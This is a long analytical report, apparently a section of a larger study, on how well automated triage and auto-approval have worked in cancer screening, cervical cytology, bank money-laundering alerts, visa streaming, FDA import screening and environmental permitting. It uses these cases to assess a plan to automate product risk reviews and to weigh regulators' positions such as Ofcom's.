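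Screening also resembles the low-risk end of a product review, since nearly all the cases are harmless. Radiologists find cancer in roughly five of every 1,000 mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. Some European programmes still have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the labour on examinations that are mostly negative. Because so many women are screened, researchers can also randomly assign them to different ways of reading mammograms and compare the results, which provides better evidence than most other uses of automated triage have.

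### The MASAI trial in Sweden

Researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University ran the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) inside Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022 they randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, a commercial AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared a scan on its own.

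The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The average therefore dropped from two readings per woman to about 1.1, which implies that roughly one woman in eight still had two readers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines these results with the trial's earlier detection figures.

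| Measure | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of interval cancers matters most for judging triage. There were 82 with AI-supported reading and 93 without it, a difference that headlines reported as a 12% cut but that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. So the trial is good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing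 many more cancers. They may well miss fewer, but the trial did not establish that.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically firmer but harder to interpret. The published percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. That is 76 more, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings, so most of the extra ones would probably have stayed hidden for at least two years without AI. Some of those might have become dangerous later, but others might never have harmed the woman, and doctors call finding such cancers overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But finding harmless cancers would also raise the measured sensitivity, so the result depends partly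 on what doctors count as a missed cancer.

The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help each reader got, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from sorting the scans and how much from the marks on them. It can't show what would have happened if no one had read the scans that scored 1 to 9.

These results took years. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the first of the trial's three analyses covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Lång's group published that analysis in 2023, along with the saving in work, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. A hospital that stopped measuring then would have known how much work it saved, but not the interval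 cancer results, which came in 2026.

Many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening, according to Lund University. In November 2026, England launched a three-year trial set to involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

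### When nobody reads the low-risk scans

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, tested the step that MASAI left out. Under their AI strategy, no radiologist would read a scan that the software rated low-risk, and two radiologists would read each remaining scan with the software's help. The 31,301 women in the study also had ordinary double reading, so none depended on the software alone. As in silent running, the double reading also let the researchers see which cancers the AI strategy would have missed.

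*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), published by the software's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, reports on an AI strategy under which radiologists would have read only 36% of the scans and total reading work would have fallen by 63.6%. The strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading. It also recalled more women for further tests, 5.5% instead of 4.8%, or about seven extra recalls for each extra cancer found.

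ScreenPoint Medical reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54. Ten of the 11 had been spotted by only one of the two radiologists, so they were probably subtle. These counts don't quite fit the detection rates, which imply a net gain of about 30 cancers rather than 43. The two sets of figures may cover different groups of cancers. Comparing two readings of the same scan also can't reveal a cancer that both missed. Finding those cancers takes years of follow-up, as in MASAI.

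A Norwegian study had similar results. Moshina and colleagues applied an AI system to 30,724 past examinations. Yao and Chae report that sending only the high-risk scans to a radiologist, and leaving the rest without a human reader, could have cut human reading by about 70%. It would also have missed 2.7% of the cancers that the screening programme had found.

MASAI cut the average number of readings per woman from two to about 1.1, and the Córdoba strategy would cut it to about 0.7. The populations and thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough, but dropping the second reader seems to provide about two-thirds of the reduction, and removing the last reader only about a third. Only the first of these steps is supported by randomised evidence. ScreenPoint Medical states that autonomous use falls outside its software's US clearance and European certificate.

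Other researchers have used AI to add scrutiny. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the scan went to a meeting of radiologists even when both readers had cleared it. Three readings did better than the usual two. In another trial, researchers used AI to pick out women whose mammograms looked normal but whose risk of cancer seemed high. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the women who then had an MRI scan had less than a fifth of the rate of "early detection failure". This works like a risk-weighted audit done early enough to help the patient.

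### Autonomous reports on chest X-rays

Hospitals in Europe can already buy software that reports some X-rays without a radiologist. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received its European CE mark in March 2022 (Morton, 2023, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). Oxipit says in *Transforming Radiology Workflows* that it was the first company certified for autonomous reports on normal chest X-rays. The software issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and people report the rest.

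Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen tested it on X-rays from 1,529 hospital patients, 1,100 abnormal and 429 normal. It recognised 99.1% of the abnormal ones, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, so it missed about ten. Morton reported that it could have removed up to 28% of the normal X-rays from radiologists' work. That is about 120 X-rays, or only 8% of the total, because most of the X-rays were abnormal.

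Automated triage saves more work where more people are healthy. Oxipit's *ChestLink autonomous AI application clinical performance* reports a study of 9,579 X-rays from Finnish primary care, in which the software had a sensitivity of 99.8% and cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays. It would have handled about 18% of all the X-rays and missed about ten abnormal ones.

AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger UK study in which ChestLink cleared 9,821 (26.5%) of the 37,048 X-rays that clinicians had judged normal. The software also cleared 426 X-rays that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and the researchers considered 15 of those errors clinically significant. The miss rate is about 0.15% if only those 15 count and 4.3% if all 426 do. A company that decides which of its own misses are material can likewise choose its result, so someone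 else should make that decision.

Plesner's group later used X-rays from 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals to test whether an AI's mistakes are worse than a radiologist's. Earlier work had shown that such tools miss few abnormal X-rays but had not established where to set the threshold, Plesner said in RSNA's *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays*. The AI tool could clear X-rays with no more critical misses than radiologists, according to MedImaging's *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray Analysis Shows Promise in Clinical Practice*, though the tool's certification did not cover this use.

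These studies are weaker evidence than MASAI because they compared the software with expert readings of the same images and did not follow patients whose X-rays nobody had read. Expert opinion is also an uncertain standard. In the Finnish study, 4,451 X-rays were normal according to the original reports, but 4,644 were normal according to a consensus of radiologists.

### Cervical smears and the 10% rule

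Cervical screening laboratories have dealt with unread cases for much longer. A technician searches a slide of cells for cancer or the changes that can lead to it, and most slides are normal. US rules, as published by eCFR, require a laboratory to review at least 10% of the cases that its technicians judged negative, including both random cases and cases from patients at higher than average risk. A qualified person must finish the review before the laboratory reports those patients' results, so the check can still protect them.

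The rules also limit workload, which none of the general laws on human oversight does. One person may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours and must spread those 100 over at least eight hours, which allows just under five minutes per slide. Laboratories may not treat this maximum as a target. A supervisor sets a lower limit for anyone whose results warrant one and reassesses each person's limit at least every six months. When a patient turns out to have cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must re-examine any of that patient's negative slides from the previous five years that it still has.

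British laboratories instead took a second look at every negative slide, for about 60 seconds each, because research had shown that this prevented misses as well as a full review of 10% of the slides, according to Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*. This is plausible because even a perfect reviewer who rescreens a random 10% will find only a tenth of the misses, so a quick look at every slide does as well if it catches one miss in ten. At least two Welsh laboratories also hid slides with known abnormalities among the rest to test whether the quick look worked.

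In the 1990s the US company NeoPath developed AutoPap, a machine that examined Pap smear slides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in September 1995 to recheck slides that people had already screened. NeoPath then asked to use it as the first reader. In September 1996 an FDA advisory panel recommended refusing the request and wanted studies that compared the machine with ordinary screening on new cases, according to The Gray Sheet's *In Brief*. After NeoPath supplied more data, the panel voted 8–0 for approval with conditions, The Gray Sheet later reported. The main study covered more than 25,000 slides from five laboratories, and the machine was more accurate overall than existing practice, according to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves NeoPath’s AutoPap For Primary Pap Smear Screening*.

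The FDA gave its approval on 5 May 1998. The approval statement, which beudamed's *Reader, Cervical Cytology Slide, Automated* reproduces, set these terms:

- The machine could release up to 25% of the slides it successfully processed, with no further review.
- It had to select at least 15% for a second human review.
- Laboratories could not use it on slides they had designated as high-risk.
- Trained staff had to operate it under a qualified supervisor.

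In 2001, the FDA extended the approval to slides prepared with a newer liquid method, according to *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology*. PubAnnotation has a copy of a text about extending approval to liquid-based slides, with the same two percentages.

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) later tested the machine, by then called FocalPoint, in a Greater Manchester trial that analysed slides from 72,837 women. The trial tested two machines that picked out the most suspicious parts of each slide for a person to examine. It also tested whether FocalPoint could clear whole slides without human review.

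The assisted readers got through 60% to 80% more slides a day, but they were 8% less sensitive to serious precancerous changes than people who searched the whole slide. In most of the missed cases, the machine had shown the reader the abnormal cells, but the reader had not recognised them. Staff also found the assisted work more monotonous. Kitchener and colleagues recommended against introducing assisted reading.

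Full clearance did much better. FocalPoint released 22% of slides and missed only 3.1% of the serious changes that the trial detected, whereas releasing 22% at random would have missed about 22% of them. Kitchener and colleagues calculated that the share missed would have been below 1% for routine samples alone. Having a person work with the machine didn't guarantee a better result than letting the machine clear the easiest slides, and only testing the two arrangements separately could show this.

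The British screening authorities then approved the clearance function, according to LabMedica's *Automated cervical cancer screening technology identifies all clear samples*. Wales began using it in October 2012, and people checked only about 20% of the samples the machine classed as negative, Castanon reports. In September 2018 Wales switched to testing first for the human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. Far fewer slides then needed reading, and Castanon expected that the clearance machine might become obsolete.

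Newer software is not always allowed to operate with less human review. The FDA's terms for Genius, an AI system for cervical slides, call for qualified cytologists and pathologists to interpret its images.

### How a product review differs

A review of a new product lacks most of the conditions that made these measurements possible.

| | Cancer screening | Review of a new product |
|---|---|---|
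| The question | Does this person have a particular disease? | Could this harm anyone, and how? |
| The evidence | An image or slide prepared in a standard way | A file that the product team helped to write |
| The true answer | A biopsy, or a diagnosis within a few years | Often unknown unless someone notices harm and traces it to the product |
| The cases | Very many, and much alike | Fewer, and often unlike one another |
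| The result of one miss | Serious harm to one patient | Possible harm to every user |
| A second chance | The next screening round | Only if the company reopens the approval |

The first two rows matter most for auto-approval, as with the chemists' models of molecules. Someone harmed by a product may also never learn what caused the harm. If a stalker finds a teenager through a location feature, the police may record a crime without anyone connecting it to the feature's launch. A company that hears of no incidents therefore knows much less than a screening programme that finds no interval cancers.

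A company that wants similar proof would also struggle to collect enough cases. MASAI needed almost 106,000 women to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 18%. A company would need even more cases if its misses were rarer or harder to recognise than interval cancers. At the 1,800 reviews a month that Meta reported, collecting just 106,000 would take nearly five years, and by then the company would have replaced the AI and the products would have changed.

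The medical results are therefore a fair argument for auto-approving narrow, repetitive categories, such as routine changes to how long a company keeps a type of data, where the company has many past cases and a clear test of harm. They are poor evidence for auto-approving most new products of every kind, even if mammography software becomes much more accurate.

### What a company can still borrow

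MASAI's design suits product reviews better than full auto-approval does. Meta's 2024 process put a team of experts from different functions on each project. A company with a similar process could send projects with low risk scores to one expert and keep the whole team for the rest. This would save a good deal of time, and someone outside the product team would still read every file. That expert would need to be able to call in the others, because the score may be wrong.

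The FDA's terms for AutoPap are also worth copying because, unlike an automation target, they set a maximum share of cases that the machine could clear and a minimum share that needed a second look. For the organisation with 30,000 cases a year, the same terms would allow at most 7,500 auto-approvals, compared with 27,000 in the earlier example, and require at least 4,500 second reviews.

Britain's quick second look transfers less well to risk reviews. Abnormal cells are visible on the slide if the reader looks in the right place, but a 60-second skim won't reveal a danger that a product file leaves out. It could still catch cases in the wrong category, such as a children's feature classified as office software.

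The five-year look-back is probably the most useful rule, because it works even with few cases. A company that already reopens related approvals after an incident could extend the search to everything it approved for the same product in the previous five years. Laboratories must also count how many negative results rescreening changes each year. If a company counted how many of its auto-approvals a second review changed, its board and regulator could track the figure from year to year.

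## What automated triage has done in banking and government

Banks and government agencies have used computers to sort legally required reviews for more than 20 years. Few of these systems have been followed up the way cancer screening programmes are, to find the cases they missed. Money-laundering controls are a partial exception.

### How banks sort money-laundering alerts

US banks must report any transaction of at least $5,000 that they suspect, or have reason to suspect, involves criminal money. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. A large bank handles too many payments for people to examine each one, so software selects which ones they review.

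Some of this software uses fixed rules, such as flagging a customer who makes several cash deposits just under $10,000. Other software scores each transaction by how unusual it is for that customer. If a transaction matches a rule or its score passes a threshold, the software raises an alert, and an investigator closes it or files a report. In effect, the system automatically approves everything else.

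Banks must report suspicion rather than proven guilt, so they can look for cases they missed without waiting for a conviction. In below-threshold testing, investigators examine a sample of transactions that scored just below the alert threshold as if they had raised alerts. If many deserve a report, the threshold is too high. The test is inexpensive, but it covers only cases near the threshold, and a launderer who has learned to look like an ordinary customer may score far below it.

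### U.S. Bank's capped alerts

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, ran these tests for years and then stopped because of the results. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted as accurate in a 2018 settlement, describes this in unusual detail.

In 2004 the bank began using a commercial monitoring system called SearchSpace. On the vendor's advice, it set the scoring part of the system to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of every alert above a given level of risk. The bank cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also ran 22 rules and capped the alerts from the six that usually produced the most. In June 2013 one report on wire transfers flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly including some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

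Managers usually justified the lower quota by saying it freed investigators for the rules, which were more likely to detect suspicious activity. But the bank was capping both queues, and that reason would only justify moving staff from one to the other. A 2005 document had already described the limits as "increasingly based on staffing levels". In 2012 the bank had more than $340 billion in assets and 32 investigators.

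In December 2009 the officer in charge of money-laundering controls sent a memo to the chief compliance officer. Staff had tested 47 items just below the SearchSpace threshold, and 17 had led to reports. The memo gives this rate as 26%, but it is 36%. By the cost formula for escalation thresholds, reviews with that success rate are worth doing as long as a missed report costs at least about three times as much as a review. The officer asked for a meeting about staffing, got no answer, and asked again in April 2010. Several months later the bank hired two investigators. By November 2011, tests on four of the rules were leading to reports in 30% to 80% of cases.

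In April 2012 the bank stopped testing, mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity and it lacked the staff to deal with it. The employee who wrote the minutes left this out, partly because the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), could ask to read them. The minutes instead recorded the argument that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway. The employee who came up with this argument had relied on a small sample in which fewer than half did.

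A new officer took over the money-laundering controls that July and ordered an end to the quota on scored alerts. In February 2013 staff replaced the quota with a fixed score threshold, chosen to still produce about 500 alerts a month. Anyone examining the settings would now have seen only a threshold based on risk scores. Someone judging another organisation's threshold should therefore ask how the organisation chose it, and whether escalated cases have ever increased when risk did.

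The OCC had also told the bank to have the system independently validated. As late as 2013, the employee who managed SearchSpace wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to acknowledge reviewing it, assuring the colleague that doing so was "not making any representation that you are validating anything".

Some failures happened after the software had raised an alert. In April 2011 it flagged an account linked to the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender whom a jury later convicted of racketeering and money laundering. An analyst sent questions to the branch, where an employee was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". With a 30-day deadline approaching, the analyst closed the alert before getting an explanation. The analyst had to get information from colleagues who wanted to keep the customer, much as a privacy reviewer may have to get it from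 the team that wants to launch.

After an OCC order in 2015, the bank reviewed six months of transactions from before it fixed its monitoring. The review produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 more reports, covering about $719 million. About 9% of the new alerts led to a report, a much lower rate than in the earlier tests. This is unsurprising because the tests had covered only activity just below the threshold, where suspicious activity is likely to be most common. The tests were good evidence that the threshold was too high, but they couldn't show how many reports the bank was missing.

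In February 2018, prosecutors charged the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, with two felonies. It agreed to pay $528 million and continue its reforms, according to the Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty, part of which the bank could satisfy through payments to other agencies. The total was $613 million, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). By then the bank employed 228 people whose work included investigating alerts, about seven times as many investigators as in 2012.

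### TD Bank's unmonitored transactions

Below-threshold testing works only on transactions that the system monitors. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* explains that the bank had excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, which handles payments such as payroll and bills. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank's accounts, and five TD employees helped one of them. The bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay $1.8 billion.

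The bank made no substantive update to its monitoring system from at least 2014 through 2022, although its business grew and became riskier, according to a court filing by the Department of Justice (2024). A more accurate model would not have caught the transactions that were excluded from monitoring. Those would have shown up only if someone had compared what the system monitored with a full list of the bank's business. A risk review can miss a product feature in the same way if nobody submits it.

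### What US supervisors now say about AI

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaces general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on money-laundering models. It recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes and watching for changes in products, clients and data. It also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. U.S. Bank's staff had found and reported the problem, but they lacked that standing.

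The guidance is not binding. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

The guidance also leaves out many AI reviewers. It covers statistical models and some AI, but excludes generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which can take actions by itself. It therefore covers a trained classifier that ranks alerts, but not a language model that reads and closes them. It also excludes simple rule-based software, so it might not have covered U.S. Bank's capped rules. The agencies expect banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for whatever the guidance omits.

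In June, regulators were asking banks how they used AI but not yet telling them what to do, according to The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026). The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners published on 4 November, mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance excluded. Its title uses the current US administration's term for AI.

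Under the framework, the strength of a bank's controls could depend more on the consequences of an error, how much the system can do alone and how closely people supervise it than on how technically sophisticated it is. For example, the OCC says a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. By the same reasoning, a tool that closes alerts deserves much stricter controls than one that summarises them, even if both run on the same model, because closing an alert may end the bank's inquiry into a possible crime.

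Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes a framework that distinguishes a person who approves each output before the bank uses it from one who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. The framework suggests that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. That matters for alerts, because a system that closed every alert would usually be right. But the law firm notes that the framework sets no new expectations for banks.

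FinCEN wants banks to use more AI. In April FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule under which banks that had properly established their anti-money-laundering programmes would face certain supervisory and enforcement actions only for the most serious deficiencies. Using AI effectively would count in a bank's favour, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance* (2026). Experimenting responsibly with new technology would not in itself expose a bank to major enforcement action, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Proposes New Rule* (2026). The rule was not yet final on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it.

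The proposal would probably not have excused U.S. Bank, since FinCEN still wants action against "significant or systematic failures". But it might make examiners less likely to pursue early signs of such a failure, such as a single run of bad test results.

In a letter of 9 June, Hill and Davidson (2026), the Republican chairmen of the House Financial Services Committee and its subcommittee on illicit finance, asked FinCEN to let banks use AI throughout their anti-money-laundering programmes. They objected that compliance costs $59 billion a year, much of it spent on tens of millions of low-value reports. They also accused regulators of inhibiting AI by "requiring parallel processes that undermine its commercial rationale", according to Ripon Advance's *Hill supports final FinCEN rule that advances AI*.

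Any AI reviewer needs a period of silent running before launch, which a bank can get by running its old and new processes side by side for a few months. A bank that keeps running both indefinitely will save little.

### The UK visa streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used a "streaming tool" to rate visa applications green, amber or red. Officers still made the decisions. But they had to examine red applications for longer and justify any approval to someone more senior, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Having to justify approvals would discourage them even among officers free of automation bias. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones.

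In 2017 the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration warned that the tool could become a de facto decision-maker. The approval rates are consistent with that warning but don't prove it. If the tool was good at recognising weak applications, those rated red would have been refused more often even without officers seeing the rating. The Home Office could have tested whether the rating influenced decisions by hiding it from officers in a random sample of cases and comparing the results.

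The Home Office never revealed how the tool weighed its factors, but admitted in a letter that nationality was one of them. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and rights, took legal action, arguing that the tool discriminated and that past refusals helped keep the same nationalities rated high-risk. Such a loop is hard for the people running the system to detect, because each new refusal looks like evidence that the rating was right.

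The groups asked the court to stop the Home Office from using the tool pending a review of how it worked. On 3 August 2020 the Home Office replied that it would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, according to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm*. The court therefore never ruled on whether the tool was lawful.

The Home Office introduced a replacement the same year, called the "interim workflow routing solution". The department processed more than 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Inspectors examined the new system that winter. They had last inspected visit visas in 2017, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations*, so the replacement had run for about two years before they reported on it.

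### The FDA's import screening

The FDA's PREDICT system scores every product line in a shipment of imported food, medicines, medical devices or cosmetics before the goods enter the country. The score is based on the product's inherent risk, the past record of the manufacturer and importer, earlier inspections and laboratory tests, and oddities in the shipping data. If the score is low enough and the paperwork is complete, the system can issue a "may proceed" decision without human review. Otherwise a reviewer sees the score and the reasons for it, and decides whether to release the goods, ask for documents or order an examination.

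Even when a reviewer reads the entry, the FDA rarely examines the goods. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, reported in 2016 that the FDA physically examined about 1% of imported food. It concluded that PREDICT had improved screening, but found that the FDA had no documented process for choosing and using outside information, such as news of a contamination scare abroad. The FDA also had no timetable for carrying out the remaining recommendations from its own 2013 evaluation of the system.

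The FDA later trained a machine-learning model on years of seafood screening data, and reported in 2020 that it could almost triple the existing method's chance of identifying a shipment that posed a public health concern. But the model learned mainly from shipments that someone had examined. If inspectors rarely open tins from a trusted supplier, the records will contain few problems with that supplier's tins, and a model trained on them will probably recommend opening even fewer. Examining a random sample of the shipments that the model rates as low-risk would prevent this and let the FDA estimate its miss rate.

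### Environmental permitting in the United States

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of what they do, fund or permit. Agencies already sort projects into three groups. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine maintenance. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes a fairly short environmental assessment. Projects likely to have significant effects need a full environmental impact statement, which can take years.

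Exclusions have their own hard trigger. An agency must check for "extraordinary circumstances", such as an endangered species at the site, that could make a normally harmless action significant. Most agencies did not count their reviews, so in 2014 the GAO relied on an estimate that about 95% were exclusions and fewer than 1% were full statements.

People can make serious mistakes with these categories. In April 2009, federal officials granted a categorical exclusion for BP's plan to drill an exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico, relying on broader studies that treated a very large spill as unlikely. A year later the well blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The plan fit the category, so an AI that applied the category correctly would have granted the exclusion too.

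In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make more use of technology in environmental reviews. The next month the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees these reviews, published a plan that included automated project screening among the functions agencies' systems should have. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of AI tools that help staff search and use past reviews.

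Researchers at the laboratory had earlier tested how well language models answer questions about impact statements. In *RAG vs. Long Context*, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that models generally did better when software first retrieved the relevant passages than when they received the whole document. The models also did better on yes-or-no questions than on open-ended problems. Current models would probably do much better. But an AI that sorts projects has to notice what an applicant's short description leaves out, and a test of how well models understand a finished document gives little evidence of that ability.

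Software could help more by comparing a project's location with maps of wetlands, flood zones and protected habitats. This would reveal, for example, a wetland that the applicant forgot or chose not to mention. The check for extraordinary circumstances would then depend less on the applicant, though only for features that someone has mapped.

Lawsuits have been one of the main ways to expose a poor review, and they have become harder to win. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a May 2025 case about a railway in Utah, the US Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and detail of an impact statement. It also said that a flaw in the statement doesn't necessarily invalidate the project's approval. The case did not involve AI or an exclusion, but an agency that automates its sorting can now rely less on courts to find its mistakes, so it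 needs to look for them itself.

### Who bore the misses

In each of these systems, most of the harm from a wrong low-risk rating fell on people outside the organisation that did the sorting.

| System | Who suffers if a bad case goes through | Who suffers if a harmless case is held up | How misses come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank alerts | Victims of the underlying crimes | Customers and investigators | Below-threshold tests, criminal investigations |
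| UK visas | The public, if a visitor breaks the rules | Genuine visitors who are refused | Later breaches of visa conditions |
| FDA imports | People who eat or use the product | Importers, especially of fresh food | Reports of illness, later inspections |
| Environmental permits | People and wildlife near the project | Developers and those who need the project | Lawsuits, accidents |

The last two columns help explain which errors organisations notice. An importer with a container of spoiling fish will complain the same day, but someone who falls ill from contaminated fish may never connect the illness to a shipment. Developers likewise know how long a permit has taken. An organisation that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise it. Visas are different because a refused applicant suffers from the error but often has little power to challenge it. The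 Home Office withdrew its tool because of how it treated those applicants, not because it had let in risky visitors.

U.S. Bank came closest to measuring what its own triage missed. Its tests worked, but the results went to managers who would have had to pay for more investigators and who could end the tests. A company that audits its auto-approvals should send the results straight to someone without that conflict of interest. Under the FTC order, Meta already has an independent assessor who could receive them. Meta should need the assessor's agreement to stop the audits.

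## What regulators have accepted and what evidence they ask for

No regulator appears to have publicly approved or forbidden an arrangement like the one in Meta's 2025 documents, in which software clears most product reviews before anyone outside the product team sees them. Ofcom has come closest to taking a position, because campaigners asked it directly.

### Ofcom's answer on automated assessments

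In June 2025, the Molly Rose Foundation organised a letter asking Ofcom to presume that mainly automated assessments fall short of the legal standard. The letter also suggested that Meta's change might itself need assessing, because the Online Safety Act lists governance among the matters an assessment must consider.

At first, an Ofcom spokesperson said that services should state "who completed, reviewed and approved their risk assessment" and that Ofcom was considering campaigners' concerns, according to The Guardian's *UK campaigners raise alarm over report of Meta plan to use AI* (2025). On 19 June, two Ofcom executives said platforms could use AI to help complete their assessments as long as people remained accountable for the process, as Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Platforms can use AI in risk assessments if humans are in charge*. In December, Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic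 failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) described Ofcom as "relaxed" about Meta using generative AI if the result met the legal standard. That is a critic's paraphrase, but it is consistent with what the executives said.

Ofcom therefore judges the finished assessment and asks for an accountable person, whatever tools the company used. The campaigners' approach would have been easier to enforce, since a regulator can ask how a document was produced more quickly than it can establish whether it is right. But their presumption would have counted against a careful assessment drafted mostly by AI and not a careless one written by hand. It would also have caused disputes about what "predominantly" automated means when a model writes the text and a person edits it.

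The weakness of Ofcom's position is that a person can be accountable for an assessment without knowing much about it. One manager could complete, review and approve a 100-page document in ten minutes and truthfully be named in all three roles. The ICO's draft test for automated decisions about individuals is stricter because it depends on whether a person actually influenced each outcome.

Ofcom's statements also concern assessments of a whole service, while most of Meta's reviews concern single features. A feature review can still determine whether an assessment happens, because a company must complete a new service assessment before making a significant change. If an AI reviewer classes a change as minor, no assessment takes place and no one has anything to sign. A company relying on Ofcom's position should therefore have a person check a sample of the changes its software classed as minor.

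### What Ofcom found in the first 104 assessments

In 2025 Ofcom collected 104 assessments, 72 on illegal content and 32 on risks to children. They totalled more than 10,000 pages, an average of nearly 100 each. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025), published on 4 December, reported "notable issues" in how providers had done the work and kept records. But many of the records were of high quality, and almost all providers sent theirs on time, according to *New Year New Risk Assessment*, a summary by the law firm Katten.

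The most important problem for anyone automating reviews was the low ratings. According to another law firm's summary, Wiggin's *What can we learn*, Ofcom accepts a "negligible" rating only where evidence shows that a harm is impossible or extremely unlikely on the service, and a company that treats a lack of data as a sign of safety has to explain why. Some providers had simply made that assumption. Nicole Nolan, an Ofcom official, said that providers should choose a higher rating where they can't see much of what happens, as on encrypted services. Her remark appears in *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, a blog post by Resolver, which sells help with these assessments. The Canadian questionnaire does the opposite, lowering the risk score when an answer is unknown.

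Ofcom praised a video games company that had rated its remaining risk of illegal hate speech as "high" even though it had moderators and user controls. The company cited the size of its service and the number of reports about voice chat. An AI reviewer that lowers a rating whenever a safeguard appears in the file would probably have rated the risk lower.

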